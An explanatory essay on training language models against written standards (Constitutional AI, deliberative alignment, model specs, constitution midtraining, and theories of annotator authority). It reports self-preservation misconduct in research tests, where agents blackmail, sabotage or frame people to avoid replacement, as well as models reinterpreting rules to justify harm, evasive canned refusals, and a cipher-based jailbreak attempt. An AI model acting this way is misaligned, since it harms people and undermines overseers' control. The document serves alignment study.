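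Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human labels of harm, with little loss of helpfulness. But the comparison was not quite fair to the human labels, because they followed a standard that the company had since dropped. The crowdworkers who supplied them had chosen whichever answer was less harmful, which taught the earlier model to give canned replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The result therefore doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do.

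The new models were rarely evasive, but with too much training they became harsh towards users or gave boilerplate responses. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are". Training against a reward model had again turned a reasonable preference into a formula, as in the gymnastics summary.

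### Deliberative alignment: the policy learns the rule too

A policy trained with Constitutional AI never reads the constitution. It sees only rewritten answers and scores, and has to infer the principles from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the policy the text of the rules, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
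2. The model receives a prompt together with the safety policy for that type of request. It reasons about the policy and then answers.
3. A judge that can also see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, including the reasoning. The model must now recall the policy from memory.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying the reward.

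In a published example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code and asks how to handle payments for a porn site so that the police can't trace him. The model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, notices that the code is an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at resisting attempts to trick it, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Safety training usually improves one of these at the expense of the other. OpenAI also found that the training carried over well to unfamiliar safety situations. But o1 could reason before answering and GPT-4o could not, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the policy.

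Demonstrations and critic seldom conflict in this pipeline because the judge has already approved every demonstration. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that either is right. If one draft in five breaks the written policy, and the judge passes all the good drafts but also a tenth of the bad ones because it misreads a clause, only 2.4% of the demonstrations will contain a violation. But during reinforcement learning, the judge rewards that same violation every time it appears, so the model can learn to produce it more often. A different judge at this second stage might disagree with the first.

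### What the companies' documents provide for

Both companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says that any other training or instruction should be consistent with the document's letter and spirit. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Lawfare that publishing it lets people see whether the company intended a bad behaviour or made a mistake in training.

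However, if the constitution conflicts with one of Anthropic's more specific guidelines, the company promises to work on updating the constitution to remove the inconsistency. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar policy. When training accidentally teaches a model something that contradicts the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a "serious bug" and changes either the behaviour or the document. The Model Spec's best-known feature, the chain of command, ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users when the model is answering, but it does not rank demonstrations against rewards.

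These commitments bind the people who run the training, but they do not change the SFT loss or the reward by themselves. A document takes precedence only if somebody notices the conflict and changes the data or the reward.

Many conflicts evidently remain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the company's released models did not fully follow it. In OpenAI's tests across the whole document, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o is due to testing older models against newer rules.

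### Filtering examples or rewriting them

Anthropic has compared several ways of applying a written standard to demonstrations. In an earlier test, Claude 4 models acted as agents in fictional companies, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this without simply rehearsing the test. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

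| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, filtered by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers written under an instruction to reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | 3 million | 1% |
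| The same advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Every example in the second row showed the model refusing misconduct much like that in the test, yet training on about 10,000 of them barely helped. Choosing examples by the score of Anthropic's ordinary reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that neither the reward model nor Claude itself captured good conduct well in these situations. Many of the model's responses avoided the misconduct without giving a reason, and filtering couldn't add one.

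The advice in the fifth row came from a procedure close to Bai and colleagues' first stage. A user describes an ethical dilemma, and Claude drafts a reply, reads the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrites the reply to fit it. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%. This is strong evidence for letting a critic edit demonstrations instead of just selecting them, but weaker evidence for the constitution, because the ablation removed the whole rewrite. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a version in which Claude revised its reply without the constitution.

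The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on either set of test-like scenarios. In the advice examples the user faces the dilemma, whereas in the test the model faces it and has tools to act on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Other changes between the two models may explain some of that difference.

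### Training on the document itself

A developer can also train a model on text about the constitution before it sees any demonstrations. This might matter because a model can learn different values from the same demonstrations, depending on the text it was trained on first. For example, a demonstration in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie could reflect a liking for cheap things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specifications, one explaining such preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents about each, then trained both copies on identical demonstrations. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

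Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents that discover they may be replaced. They wrote a specification about self-preservation, trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on documents about it, and fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed the specification. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. When they instead fine-tuned the models on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, misconduct fell only to 48% and 14%.

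They call that second approach a deliberative alignment baseline, but it copies only the fine-tuning stage, not the reinforcement learning. With up to 80,000 conversations, it caught up with the first approach on one of the two models, where both brought misconduct close to zero. The test scenarios were new to the models, but the specification had covered their theme, explaining at length why a model shouldn't do harm to avoid being replaced.

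Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on the much broader text of Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. They don't claim that it would survive rewards that teach the opposite, such as rewards for cheating on tasks, and they list making rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

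### Why should a demonstrator, a rater or a rule count at all?

So far we have compared signals by the behaviour they produce. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks what entitles annotators to influence a model at all, and gives three possible answers. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about some fact. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model behaves. Coyne mostly discusses people who compare outputs, but the same reasons can apply to people who write them, and to critics trained on either group's work.

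Suppose a user asks about a line with an offensive word in a popular song. The demonstrator quotes the line in full, but a reward model gives a higher score to a version with the word blanked out.

If annotation is an extension of the designers' judgement, the designers only have to ask which answer they would have written. They may overrule the demonstrator, the reward model or both, because each matters only as a prediction of what the designers want. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened contractors partly by how often the contractors agreed with them.

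If annotators supply evidence, the designers have to ask who is more likely to be right, and about what. Whether a word is offensive depends on what the community thinks. One demonstrator is a single data point on that, so a reward model trained on a representative sample of people should usually prevail. For a question about a drug dose, a pharmacist's demonstration should usually beat a reward model trained on the choices of laypeople. Suppose the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and the reward model 75%, their errors are independent, and only two answers are possible. When they disagree, the pharmacist is right with probability

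$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.75.$$

The designers' own taste is irrelevant here. If they ignored the evidence because they disliked the answer, they would be acting irrationally.

Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority, but that a randomly chosen or representative group can acquire some if the company agrees to be bound by it. The group's decision would then override the demonstration, even if the designers thought the group was mistaken. A reward model's verdict would override the demonstration only to the extent that it accurately reflected the group's decisions. A reward model trained on contractors whom the company had picked for agreeing with it would have no authority.

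The last two views can lead to different training even from the same votes. Suppose a representative panel prefers the blanked-out version by 55 to 45. If the vote is evidence about the community, the reward model should learn the split and score the two versions only 0.2 points apart. If the vote is an exercise of authority, it may settle the matter, and the model should always blank out the word. Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point for the authority view, but notes that some philosophers doubt it.

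Coyne advises using the extension view for style, the evidence view for offensiveness and factual accuracy, and the authority view for political controversies. Each would have its own annotators, instructions and way of counting votes. This leaves open how much weight each should get when they conflict over the same answer, and Coyne concedes that the three views apply to that question too.

A written rule gets its authority from whoever wrote it. When a company chooses the principles, as in Constitutional AI, it extends its own judgement, though the model applying a word like "harmful" also draws on evidence in its pretraining text of what people mean by the word. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of outsiders chooses the principles, which gives the principles some claim to authority. Anthropic's constitution may be the final authority over the company's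 other training material, but it isn't an authority in Coyne's sense, because the company wrote it and can rewrite it. OpenAI invites public comment on the Model Spec, but its own staff approve the changes.

Coyne's main worry about mixing the views is that a company could advertise one and practise another. If it presented its raters as independent while removing those who disagreed with it, the raters would seem responsible for the model's harms even though the company had kept control.

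### A rule still needs an interpreter

A model has to read the constitution and decide how it applies to each answer, so that model's errors affect the verdict. Adding a list of principles to the prompt won't remove a judge model's preference for machine-written prose. The problem is worse when the text is more general, because applying a value to a particular answer usually takes more judgement than applying a specific rule. Anthropic's 84-page constitution, for example, aims to instil values in Claude by discussing the rationale behind them, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

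The interpreter can also use that freedom in its own favour. Li and colleagues trained two models on a specification with five bare rules and found that they sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions. The rate of this behaviour, which they call policy misuse, was 20% in one model and 6% in the other.

A written rule makes a judge's errors easier to find and correct. When a reward model overrates an answer, people can check it only against another set of human preferences. When a judge misreads a principle, anyone can compare its verdict with the text, and people can review cases where two judges read the text differently. The developer can then change the wording. Bai and colleagues dealt with the harsh answers by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and the tone seemed to improve without new human labels. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written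 constitution that needs case law, and therefore includes worked examples near the difficult boundaries.

Better-written rules can also reduce the errors directly. Li and colleagues tested two extended versions of their five rules, equal in length. Adding detailed sub-rules cut policy misuse from 20% to 12% in the first model and from 6% to 2% in the second. Explaining the reasons for the rules cut it to 2% and 0%, respectively.

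But this reply applies only to errors that somebody notices. As with GPT-4o's labels, disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that both sides share, such as when the judge and the model writing the demonstrations misread a principle in the same way. Finding those mistakes takes a random sample of human judgements, but Constitutional AI was designed to work without human labels of harm.
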